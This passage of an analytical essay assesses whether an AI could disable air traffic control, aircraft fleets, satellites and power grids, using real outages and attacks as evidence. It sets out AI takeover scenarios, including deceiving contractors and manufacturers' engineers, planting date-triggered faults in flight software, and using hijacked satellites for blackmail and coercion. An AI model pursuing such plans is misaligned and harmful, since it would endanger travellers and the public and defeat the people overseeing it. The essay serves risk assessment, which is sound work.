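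Officials chose to stop the flights when the FAA knew only that the network was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Bedford recalled in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the team to do what they needed to if they weren't completely sure it was safe. This caution protects passengers, but it also makes flights easy to stop, because an attacker would only need to make the data look untrustworthy.

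L3Harris blocked traffic from the two sites, which stabilized the network, and technicians turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Airlines took much longer to recover because their planes and crews were in the wrong places. Airports ran short of parking space, and Chicago's O'Hare closed a runway to store aircraft, according to LBC's *US flights resume after millions stranded in longest nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on November 13, including 9,082 by major airlines, and noted that the ground stop did not cause all of them. Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million affected passengers. Reuters does not say which days its total covers, but it probably includes some later cancellations.

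Officials found no evidence of an attack and said an international Microsoft outage around the same time was unrelated. The companies involved still disagree about who was at fault. Citing a preliminary analysis, Bedford blamed improper configuration and a bad installation, while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The company that owns the router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it.

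The network was supposed to be far more reliable than this. The FAA (2015) called for availability of up to 0.9999971 for its critical services, which allows about 90 seconds of downtime a year. It planned to achieve this mainly by sending signals along physically separate routes. Separate routes protect against a cut cable, but much less against a flood of messages that can spread along both. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. This was a common-cause failure, and an attacker who understood the network could try to cause one deliberately.

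The attacker would first need access to the network. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* states, without naming a source, that the network has no internet connection and that an attack would need a person inside an FAA facility. If so, the isolation is an obstacle, but contractors regularly visit these sites to install equipment built elsewhere. An AI could try to deceive a contractor or tamper with the equipment before it arrived.

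### Other times the flights stopped

In September 2014, an FAA contract employee deliberately set a fire that destroyed critical telecommunications equipment at the en route air traffic control center near Chicago (Hampton, 2015, *FAA's Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient*). Neighboring centers took over the airspace, and the FAA needed more than two weeks to restore full service. Thousands of flights were delayed or canceled, but no aircraft crashed.

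A regional failure in September 2025 was also more complete than the one in 2026. Two cut fiber-optic cables knocked out radar and communications for controllers at both of Dallas's main airports and led to a five-hour ground stop, according to CBS News' *North Texas communications outage disrupts flights last week*. Controllers elsewhere still had working equipment, which they might not have in a nationwide attack.

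The fastest emptying of US airspace took place on September 11, 2001. At about 9:45 a.m., after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft to land at the nearest suitable airport. The skies were almost clear by 12:15 p.m. The 9/11 Commission found that about 4,500 aircraft had landed without incident. That was more than were flying when the 2026 ground stop began, but controllers in 2001 had working radar and radios. The US has never had to land that many aircraft after losing both nationwide.

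On January 11, 2023, a damaged database file disabled the system that warns pilots about hazards such as closed runways, according to The Hill's *FAA says 'damaged database file' likely to blame for system outage*. Radar and radio kept working, but the FAA paused domestic departures from about 7:30 a.m. until just before 9. About 9,700 flights were delayed and 1,300 canceled. The agency later found that contract workers had deleted the files by mistake, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

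All of these failures stayed within one country. Other countries run their own air traffic networks, with different equipment and staff, so to stop flights worldwide, an AI would have to break into many of them or find something they share.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Nearly all airliners use satellite navigation, and people already disrupt it on a large scale. Jamming drowns out the satellites' radio signals, and spoofing imitates them with false data. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted about 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024, up from 260,000 in 2023. There were around 40 million flights in 2024, so this was roughly one incident per hundred flights. Most incidents were in and around conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing alone affected 1,500 flights a day by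 August 2024, up from 300 in January.

Jamming is usually obvious, because the receiver loses its position and the crew gets a warning. Spoofing can be more confusing. The map may show the aircraft in another country, the clock may jump, and the terrain alarm may sound a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is 10 km above the ground. Crews who often hear false alarms may learn to ignore them, which is dangerous near mountains. In September 2023, a spoofed business jet almost entered Iranian airspace without permission. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost satellite navigation near Grozny, in Russia, but the aircraft crashed because Russian air defense fire had damaged it. Hundreds of thousands of incidents have caused a lot of extra work but very few accidents.

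Pilots who lose satellite navigation have other ways to find their position. Inertial sensors keep working, although their error can grow by a few kilometers an hour. Ground beacons give an aircraft its direction or distance from a known point, and instrument landing systems guide it to the runway by radio. The FAA is keeping its distance beacons and most of its landing systems, but it plans to reduce its main direction beacons (VORs) from nearly 900 to about 590 by 2030. It has chosen the remaining VORs so that an aircraft losing satellite navigation over the contiguous United States should be within about 185 km of an airport where it can land without satellite guidance. The US also shut down LORAN-C, a long-range radio navigation system, in 2010.

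The remaining beacons should be enough for aircraft to land safely, but they would not support normal traffic for long. Because removing beacons saves money every year and keeping them helps only in an emergency, this safeguard could easily weaken further.

Interference from the ground has a limited range because these signals travel in nearly straight lines. A transmitter at sea level can reach an aircraft at an altitude of 10.7 km only within about 370 km, beyond which the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. Interference across every continent would require a very large number of transmitters, already built and in place, or an attack on the satellites themselves.

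### A fault shared by a whole fleet

The strongest case that airliners would crash involves a hidden fault in software that thousands of aircraft share. The fault would already be on board at takeoff, so the AI would not need a connection to each aircraft in flight.

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the plane lost height only briefly, but the crew diverted to Tampa and more than a dozen people went to hospital. Airbus traced the likely cause to one of the computers that control the elevators, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data. On November 28 Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. The European regulator ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next normal passenger flight.

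Engineers restored an earlier version of the software on most of the aircraft, which took two or three hours each. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix. The recall confirmed that one software version can put a large part of the world's fleet at risk. But the fault had appeared on one flight, which landed safely, and the airlines fixed nearly all the other aircraft within days.

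The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a deadly fault can get through certification. Software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes were more than four months apart, and regulators grounded the fleet after the second. To disable all aircraft at once, an AI would need its fault to stay hidden until it appeared on every aircraft at about the same time.

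Certified aircraft software has contained a fault triggered by elapsed time. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all power from its main generators if their four control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a counter in each unit would overflow. The four units ran the same software and would have failed together, which dissimilar redundancy is meant to prevent. Boeing found the problem in a laboratory. Each aircraft's count ran from its last power-up, so the fleet would not have failed on one day. A malicious programmer could make that happen by tying the fault to a calendar date instead.

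A deliberate fault would still have to get through a long series of checks. For software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, developers must trace every piece of code to a written requirement, and someone other than its author must verify it. Regulators then review the evidence. They expect such failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but that target concerns accidents and gives little assurance against sabotage. If the approved software contains no planted fault, the attacker must replace it later, which on newer aircraft means forging or stealing a digital signature. Mechanics normally load flight-control software on the ground, and airlines do so on different schedules, so a routine update might take months to reach a whole fleet.

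An emergency recall shortens those months to days, and it may also shorten the checking. Most A320 operators returned to an earlier version of the software, which reduces the risk from rushed checks because that version has already been used in service. An AI that corrupted new emergency software would have a better chance, but it would first need a convincing emergency, and it would then have to deceive the manufacturer's engineers while they were examining that computer most closely.

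Once installed, the fault would also have to overcome the other flight computers, any mechanical controls and the pilots. If it did so on 6,000 aircraft while a third of them were flying with 150 people each, about 300,000 people could die. The AI could rehearse in simulators, but testing the fault on real aircraft would risk discovery, and a single early failure could lead regulators to ground the rest of the fleet.

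## Satellites

An AI that switched off every satellite would do less immediate harm than many people expect, because most services on the ground can run without satellites for hours or days, and some can do so indefinitely. About 15,800 working satellites orbited the Earth in May 2026. Roughly two-thirds belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km). Satellites carry internet traffic, phone calls and television, photograph the ground and the weather, and broadcast navigation signals. Those signals also set a huge number of clocks, which is probably the most important service satellites provide, though people notice it least.

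### Time signals and backup clocks

Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites carry atomic clocks and orbit at an altitude of 20,180 km. Each one broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and with several satellites it can calculate its position and the exact time. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so the system's timing errors must be far smaller than a microsecond to place a car on the right street. Phone companies, power companies and stock exchanges use GPS as a free and extremely accurate clock.

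When the signal disappears, a good GPS clock goes into holdover, meaning it keeps running on its own oscillator and slowly drifts. The durations people usually quote come from *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A rubidium atomic clock stayed accurate to 1 microsecond for about 73 hours without its antenna, and was off by about 5 microseconds after 110 hours. A cesium clock was still accurate to 0.3 microseconds after about eight months. Each figure describes a single clock that had been well adjusted beforehand. Few companies own cesium clocks, which are large, expensive and hard to maintain, and many GPS clocks contain only a quartz oscillator, which drifts faster than rubidium.

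Mobile phone networks are the most exposed to a loss of GPS. Neighboring base stations must agree on the time to within about 1 to 10 microseconds, depending on the technology, and US networks contain hundreds of thousands of GPS clocks. Lombardi concludes that the networks could not keep operating without GPS. He expects stock exchanges to continue trading, with less protection for investors. He also expects power companies to run the grid much as they did before GPS, with more manual work and poorer measurements.

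*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) estimates how quickly mobile service would decline without GPS by averaging curves based on the opinions of seven experts. The average shows very few problems for the first 48 hours, a rapid decline until about the fourth day, and a slower one after that. Wired networks would hardly change. The researchers emphasize that these are guesses about something that has never happened, but they fit the measured drift of rubidium clocks fairly well.

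Backup clocks need electricity too. In December 2025 a power cut hit NIST, which keeps official civilian time in the United States, and its emergency generators failed to start. RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025) reports a time error of 4.8 microseconds. If an AI cut the power as well as the satellite signals, many phone masts would stop working when their batteries ran out, probably long before their clocks drifted too far.

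A wrong GPS signal can be worse than none, because a clock switches to holdover, keeping time on its own, only when it detects a problem. In January 2016, a mistake in the GPS ground system caused some satellites to broadcast a time correction that was off by about 13 microseconds. The error lasted about half a day, set off alarms at telecom companies and interrupted some digital radio, but phone networks kept running. An AI could start with a smaller error and increase it gradually to avoid those alarms. But the error would take time to grow large enough to matter, and engineers comparing GPS with independent clocks could notice it in the meantime.

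### Communication and images

Satellites carry less than 5% of communication, according to a common estimate. The estimate probably comes from the US ocean agency NOAA, whose *Submarine Cables* cites a 2009 United Nations report that cables carry over 95% of international data and voice traffic. ITU (2026), a report by the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the cables' share of intercontinental data at over 99%.

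The higher figure is poorly supported. Mauldin (2023), in *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?*, traced one version of it to his own company, the research firm TeleGeography, which had cited US government statistics in which satellites made up 0.37% of the country's international capacity. The latest of those statistics were for 2013, six years before Starlink launched its first large batch of satellites. These estimates all leave out communication within a country, most of which goes through cables and phone masts on land. The satellite share is very likely still small, but the 5% figure is not a current measurement.

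Satellites carry a small share of the world's traffic, but ships, aircraft over oceans and remote villages often have no other connection. Satellites also deliver most television in sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands. An AI that controlled broadcast satellites could cut these places off or show them false news. It would have much less power over Europe, North America or East Asia, where people have plenty of other connections.

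Losing satellite images would cause harm more slowly. Weather forecasts would get worse within days, especially over oceans, but forecasters would still have ground stations, balloons, radar and reports from aircraft. Farmers and mapmakers can usually wait for new images, though armed forces often can't.

### What a GPS outage would cost

The usual estimate for a US GPS outage, about $1 billion a day, comes from O'Connor and colleagues' study, which NIST commissioned. The study assumed that GPS failed for 30 days and that the Russian, European and Chinese navigation systems failed with it, but SatNews' *Colorado Springs-Controlled GPS Satellites Vital to U.S. Economy, Daily Life* (2019) presents the figure as the loss from a one-day GPS failure. Phone companies' average estimated loss rises from $37 million on day 1 to $431 million on day 30, while industries that need to know positions,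 such as shipping, would suffer at once. In the spring planting season, the total could be 50% higher because so many American farmers steer their machinery by GPS.

A GPS outage would cost the United States about a tenth as much per day as COVID-19, which the country survived with its government intact. This comparison uses the $14 trillion forecast in the USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19’s Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023), which works out to about $9.6 billion a day over the 1,461 days from January 2020 to December 2023.

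The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it makes a satellite outage look slightly too easy to absorb. The USC Schaeffer Center team found that online shopping and working from home offset part of the pandemic's cost, and both require working communications. If phone networks failed after a few days without GPS, people could do less of either. Neither estimate covers an outage that coincides with a blackout and grounded aircraft, as the scenario requires.

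### The attack on KA-SAT

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet network covering much of Europe. US officials blamed the Russian military, according to press reports listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Viasat, which owns the network, reported in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

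The hackers got into the network on the ground through a badly configured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote essential data in customers' modems, so they didn't need to touch the satellite. TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers* quotes Viasat as saying that the modems could no longer connect but were not permanently unusable. ZDNET's *Viasat Feb cyber attack impacted tens of thousands of customers* reports that Viasat found no evidence of interference with the satellite.

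Viasat stabilized the network within days, but more than a month after the attack it had shipped tens of thousands of replacement modems and was still sending more. The attack also cut the satellite link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept generating electricity because their own controllers ran them, and engineers used the link only for remote monitoring.

### The Starlink outage

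Starlink's failure on July 24, 2025, affected far more people and ended much sooner. The service had more than 6 million users in about 140 countries and territories, according to New India Abroad's *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage*. Users in the US and Europe began losing their connections at around 3 p.m. Eastern time. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured a drop in traffic to 16% of its normal level, as reported in Malik's *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*. Most service returned after about two and a half hours.

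Nobody had attacked Starlink. The company blamed internal software that runs the core of its network, and Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) notes that the company ruled out problems with satellites or other hardware. Independent measurements support this account. In *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), the monitoring company ThousandEyes describes terminals reconnecting gradually and in no clear regional pattern, as one would expect if central software was restarting.

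The Starlink outage was a common-cause failure. Thousands of satellites in separate orbits became unusable at the same time because they shared software, so an AI wouldn't have to hack them one at a time. But Starlink's engineers still controlled their systems, whereas an intruder could obstruct repairs, for example by deleting backups or changing passwords. KA-SAT is a better guide to how long recovery might take after an attack, especially if the attacker damages equipment in people's homes.

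### An AI that controls hundreds of satellites

In an August 2026 analysis, a writer with a background in space science considered how much power an AI could gain from satellites alone. The analysis assumes that a superintelligence already exists and has secretly taken over several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. In this scenario, the AI can persuade people and do simple online tasks, such as sending messages or trading shares. But it has no robots, factories, land or human agents, and it can't take over well-protected military satellites.

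First the AI uses satellites to gather information. With 500 imaging satellites, it could photograph most places in daylight about every six hours, clouds permitting. It tracks ships, factories and harvests to make money on the markets, and looks for officials' unexplained wealth or secret visits. The best commercial images show details about 30 cm across, enough to follow a car but not to recognize a face.

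The AI then secretly uses what it has learned. It leaks pictures to journalists to influence elections, blackmails officials, or gives one side in a conflict the locations of the other side's forces. In the last phase, it openly disrupts flights, financial markets, phone networks and broadcasts, and offers to stop if governments obey.

The writer concludes that the AI could easily cause disruption and could coerce people to a limited extent, but could not gain lasting control. Once it attacked openly, operators could identify the satellites it had taken over, shut down the ground stations it was using and fix the weaknesses that let it in. Governments could shoot down some satellites as a last resort. The AI couldn't launch replacements, whereas people on the ground could switch to cables, backup clocks and other equipment, so its position would get worse every day while its opponents recovered.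 The writer thinks the AI would do better to stay in the second phase.

This argument is convincing for an AI that has only satellites. But the middle phase depends mostly on the AI's assumed skill at persuasion, and a blackmailer would usually learn more from a hacked email account than from a satellite photograph. The restriction to satellites is also artificial. An AI that could break into 10 to 15 satellite companies could probably break into other companies, and it might attack the backups that the writer expects to save people. The analysis therefore suggests that satellites are unlikely to be the main weapon, but it can't settle whether attacking them would help an AI that was also attacking power and communications on the ground.

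### Is it fair to leave out military satellites?

The analysis leaves out well-protected military satellites because they seem very robust. The KA-SAT case offers some support for this, since Viasat officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extra controls had protected its government customers, who used the same satellite as the customers who lost service. Armed forces also encrypt and authenticate commands to their own satellites and keep the control networks separate from the public internet.

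However, GPS is itself a military system, run by US military personnel in Colorado, so an AI that can't take over protected military satellites presumably can't switch it off. The AI could still jam or imitate GPS signals, but most commercial satellites would be unsuitable for this because their transmitters and antennas are built for other frequencies, and software can't replace an antenna. The August analysis nevertheless uses the cost of a complete GPS outage, $1 billion a day, as the most that its AI could cost the United States. Under the analysis's own assumptions, the actual cost would probably be much lower.

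The exclusion is reasonable for an AI like today's, but for a superintelligence it is an assumption about capability that favors the defenders. The controls' success against human hackers in 2022 is little evidence of how they would fare against a much better attacker. A break in the cryptography would be especially hard to fix on old satellites, because nobody can visit them to install new equipment.

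Dropping the exclusion would make the disruption worse, but the AI would still have to disable four separately run systems to remove satellite navigation entirely. Europe's Galileo system failed for nearly a week in July 2019 because of a fault on the ground, and few people noticed because their receivers also used GPS. Taking over GPS would not keep the AI in power much longer either, since it would still depend on ground stations that people could find and shut down.

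### Using satellites as weapons

Some security researchers worry more that attackers could make a hijacked satellite collide with others. In Pultarova, *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Kristjan Keskküla of CR14, an Estonian cybersecurity center, says he thinks an AI could do this within as little as two years, and points out that many older satellites have no protection against hacking. One crash could create thousands of fragments, which could hit more satellites and create more fragments. Clémence Poirier of ETH Zurich says in the same article that nobody knows of any AI-enabled attack on a space system so far.

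How far a hijacked satellite could travel depends on its engine. Suppose it has a mass of 500 kg and an electric thruster that produces 0.1 newtons of force, about the weight of two sheets of paper. Its acceleration is 0.1/500, or 0.0002 meters per second squared. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, its velocity would change by about 17 meters per second.

A satellite at an altitude of 550 km, where many Starlink satellites fly, is about 6,920 km from the center of the Earth and travels at about 7.6 km per second. If it is pushed gently and steadily along its path, the altitude it gains is roughly twice the orbit's radius times the velocity change, divided by the orbital speed. A velocity change of 0.017 km per second each day would therefore raise it by 2 × 6,920 × 0.017/7.6, or roughly 30 km a day. At that rate, it could reach the orbits of many neighbors within a day or two, and the old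 debris around 800 km in about eight days.

GPS satellites are a much harder target. A satellite in a circular orbit moves at about 7.6 km per second at 550 km, but only about 3.9 km per second at GPS altitude. A slow spiral from the lower orbit to the higher one requires a total velocity change equal to the difference, about 3.7 km per second. At 17 meters per second a day, the climb would take more than 200 days. With an exhaust speed of 20 km per second, which is typical of electric thrusters, the satellite would use about 17% of its mass, or 85 kg, as fuel. That is usually more than a satellite in low orbit carries. Operators would also have months to notice it climbing.

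Satellites in low orbit would collide at an average of about 10 km per second, and a crash between two 500 kg satellites at that speed would release about as much energy as three tons of TNT. Hitting a chosen target is difficult because a satellite at that speed covers 10 meters in a thousandth of a second, and public tracking data can be wrong by kilometers after a satellite maneuvers. If the AI had hacked an operator, it could more easily crash two of that operator's satellites into each other, because it could read both positions from their onboard receivers and stop either one from getting out of the way.

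### If satellites stopped avoiding each other

An AI might not need to target satellites individually, because disabling the system that plans their maneuvers would leave thousands of them with only chance to prevent collisions. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) cites company figures showing that Starlink satellites made 148,696 maneuvers to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. One maneuver can also lead to others, because a satellite that moves may get in another's way. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes a single maneuver to avoid an outside object that led to as many as 41 more within Starlink.

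Thiele and colleagues calculated how long it would take for a possible collision to occur by chance, a time they call the CRASH Clock. Their method treats satellites like molecules in a gas. A layer 30 km thick at an altitude of about 550 km, with two satellites per 10 million cubic kilometers, contains some 3,600 satellites. If any pass within 10 meters counts as a possible collision, each satellite sweeps out a dangerous volume of about 260 cubic kilometers a day. Its chance of meeting another satellite is then about 1 in 19,000 a day. Multiplying by 3,600 satellites, and halving because each encounter involves two, gives about 0.09 encounters a day, or one every 11 days in that layer alone.

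Across all of low orbit, including debris and old rocket parts, the average wait for a possible collision fell from 164 days in January 2018, before companies began launching satellites by the thousand, to 5.5 days in June 2025. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, which publishes updates, gave 3.0 days for March 2026, and by May 4 the average was 2.5 days. That means a 33% chance of at least one possible collision in the first 24 hours.

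These figures estimate the time until two satellites pass within 10 meters of each other, and satellites that close may not collide. Counting only closer approaches raised the June 2025 figure from 5.5 to 23 days. The same ratio would raise the May 2026 figure to about ten days. The calculation also assumes that every operator stops maneuvering. If an AI disabled only one company's satellites, other operators could still move theirs out of the way.

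A first collision within days or weeks is therefore plausible, but a chain reaction would take decades to centuries, according to Thiele and colleagues. Even a large cloud of fragments fills very little of the space around the Earth, and most pieces travel for years without hitting anything big. The researchers compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill rather than to a Hollywood-style end to spaceflight. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and in 2009 an American communications satellite hit a dead Russian one. Debris from both is still in orbit, yet operators have launched thousands of satellites since.

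The delay comes from physics, so a more intelligent attacker could not simply skip it. An AI could speed up the early stages by deliberately crashing many satellites, but it would need to control them for days, and each crash would use up satellites it controlled. Nearly all the fragments would stay far below GPS and the large communications satellites in geostationary orbit. Operating in low orbit would be riskier and more expensive for years, and people would probably launch fewer replacements, but the debris would do little to help a strike meant to succeed within hours.

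## Power grids

An AI could probably cause a large blackout by disabling a fairly small part of a grid, because automatic protection would then switch off much of the rest. Keeping the power off would be harder, because engineers can usually restart an undamaged grid within a day or so. To make a blackout last several weeks, the AI would have to destroy equipment or keep undoing the repairs.

### How a local fault becomes a blackout

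A grid stores very little electricity, so at every moment power stations have to generate almost exactly as much as customers use. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how operators forecast demand minutes to days ahead and schedule reserves to meet it. When customers use more than the power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. Other power stations then raise their output within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, automatic switches cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, a step called load shedding.

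Devices called relays also protect individual lines, transformers and generators. They measure current and voltage, and open a large switch called a circuit breaker when a reading becomes dangerous. This usually keeps a fault small. On November 26, 2026, a short circuit cut power to parts of Israel for about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026).

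When a relay disconnects a busy line, the electricity immediately flows along other lines. If those become overloaded, their relays disconnect them too. Each relay protects one piece of equipment, even when the rest of the grid depends on that equipment staying on. Operators therefore run the grid so that it keeps working if it loses any single large component. That rule does not cover an attacker who disables several at once.

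Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in a cascade on April 28, 2025. S&P Global reports that three disconnections within seconds removed 2,200 MW of generation in southwestern Spain. The voltage rose, which caused more generators to disconnect and raised the voltage further. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to reduce demand, started but could not stop the collapse. Engineers design it mainly to counter a falling frequency, and it tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. The cascade took about 90 seconds (Digital Substation) and cut power to nearly 60 million people (Daily Maverick, 2025).

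ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that included power oscillations and poor voltage control. No attacker was involved. A panel of 49 experts needed ten months to identify these causes, even with the operators' data. Someone planning such a collapse would have to predict much of it in advance, with worse data. An attacker could avoid having to make these predictions by disabling far more equipment than necessary, but that would require access to more sites.

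### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems that start them. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, a process called a black start. Hydroelectric stations are good at this because falling water can turn a turbine with very little electricity. Operators use the first station to power a line to the next one, then reconnect customers in small groups so that demand never gets far ahead of supply. The result is a small working grid, called an island. Once several islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and join them together.

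Spain and Portugal began restoring power at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse, starting with hydroelectric stations in both countries, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first black starts failed and that some lines kept disconnecting. Portugal's transmission network was working again at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

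The two countries also had neighbors with working grids. *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) describes how connections to other countries and gas and hydroelectric power stations helped with the restart. In a simultaneous attack, the neighbors might have no power either, and engineers might have to coordinate the restart with failing phones. They could still restart the grids, but it would take longer.

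The equipment in Spain and Portugal was mostly undamaged. Engineers can close a switch in seconds once they know it is safe, but large transformers can take years to replace. They raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near cities. The biggest weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers mostly build them to order. Utilities keep some spares, but probably not enough to replace dozens at once.

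*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that hackers could burn out transformers by switching huge numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes. No known cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer. Relays should disconnect a transformer before it overheats, and many transformers also have mechanical protection that responds to gas or pressure inside the tank and cannot be reprogrammed. If these safeguards failed, the grid itself could supply enough energy to cause the damage. In a 2007 US government test, engineers wrecked a diesel generator using only remote commands.

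### What hackers and accidents have done

On December 23, 2015, hackers caused the first known blackout by cyberattack when they disconnected substations belonging to three power companies in Ukraine. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call center so that customers couldn't report the outage. Staff had to go to the substations to restore service by hand, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. That took about six hours, according to TechCentral. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack*, from E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's center for sharing threat information, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

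A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv by attacking a transmission substation, which handles power for a larger area. Researchers who studied later malware of this kind told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that the attacks on Ukraine had caused local blackouts but had never collapsed the whole system.

The attack on Poland on December 29, 2025, reached many more sites but had less effect. During a spell of snow and freezing weather, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team, compares the attack to arson. The hackers damaged controllers at the farms, and operators lost remote contact with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. The hackers had spent a long time inside the heating plant's network, but security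 software blocked their destructive program.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the hackers had also stopped a steam turbine at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. For several months before that, the attack had looked like a complete failure. The plant's operators responded quickly and nobody lost heat. The hackers had got in through a private mobile-data network, which a plant's owner might easily assume outsiders can't reach.

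In July 2026, hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British generator for four days, according to World Israel News' *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (2026), which relays a report in The Telegraph. The British government said the wider system was never at risk. In the United States, no one had breached the grid on a large scale by March 2026, according to McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

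Accidents have been far more destructive. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut off, and a fault in the alarm software kept operators from noticing. The failures spread and blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. Knake's 2017 memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, puts the cost of the blackout at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

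| Event | Cause | Who lost power | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers disconnected substations | About 225,000 customers (E-ISAC) | About 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Hackers attacked a transmission substation | Part of the city | About an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | Hackers damaged controllers and stopped one turbine | Nobody (CERT Polska) | No loss of supply to restore |
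| North America, August 2003 | Lines touched trees and alarm software failed | 50 million people (Knake) | Up to 4 days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage rose and generators disconnected | Nearly 60 million people | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain (Digital Substation) |

Given the two accidents, a very large blackout is almost certainly possible. The hackers may have been less capable than a superintelligence would be, or may have wanted to do only limited damage, so their attacks are weak evidence of how much a grid can withstand.

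### What missiles have done to Ukraine's grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid physically as well as with software. By February 2026 it had carried out 5,796 strikes, according to a study described in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. In the worst part of the previous winter, Ukraine's conventional power stations could supply at most about two-thirds of estimated peak demand. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that the grid nearly collapsed. It has kept working because of protective structures, stocks of spare equipment and constant repairs.

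Ukrainians have still suffered badly. In late 2024, most regions had scheduled power cuts of up to eight hours a day (*Ukraine fears nuclear plants are in Russia's sights*, The Irish Times, 2024). The UN found that damage to heating systems during the winter of 2025–26 left hundreds of thousands of people without heat for weeks at temperatures below −20°C (*Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, Outlook India).

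The strikes also show why transmission equipment matters. On November 7, 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but that damage to substations and lines was causing serious shortages in Kyiv and several regions. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* reports that DTEK, a private energy company, restored power to nearly 8 million households that month, though this total probably counts many households more than once. The article also gives a forecast of shortages during 8% to 68% of the hours from November to March, depending largely on further attacks. Rebuilding the energy sector would cost about $91 billion over the long term, according to a World Bank estimate in Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii*.

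Russia is apparently attacking Ukraine's power grid to coerce the country as well as disrupt it. Analysts cited in EMPR.media's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says* think the current campaign aims to make life so unbearable that Ukraine gives in. Ukraine has entered its fifth winter of full-scale war without doing so. An AI with access only to software would find it harder to keep up the pressure, because the owner of a hacked substation may have disconnected it from the network by the time of the next attack, which would not protect it from a missile.

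Ukraine's experience is a less reliable guide to a sudden attack on everything at once. Russia spread its attacks over years, which gave engineers time to adapt, and Ukraine could import equipment and electricity from countries that were not under attack.

### Lloyd's blackout scenario

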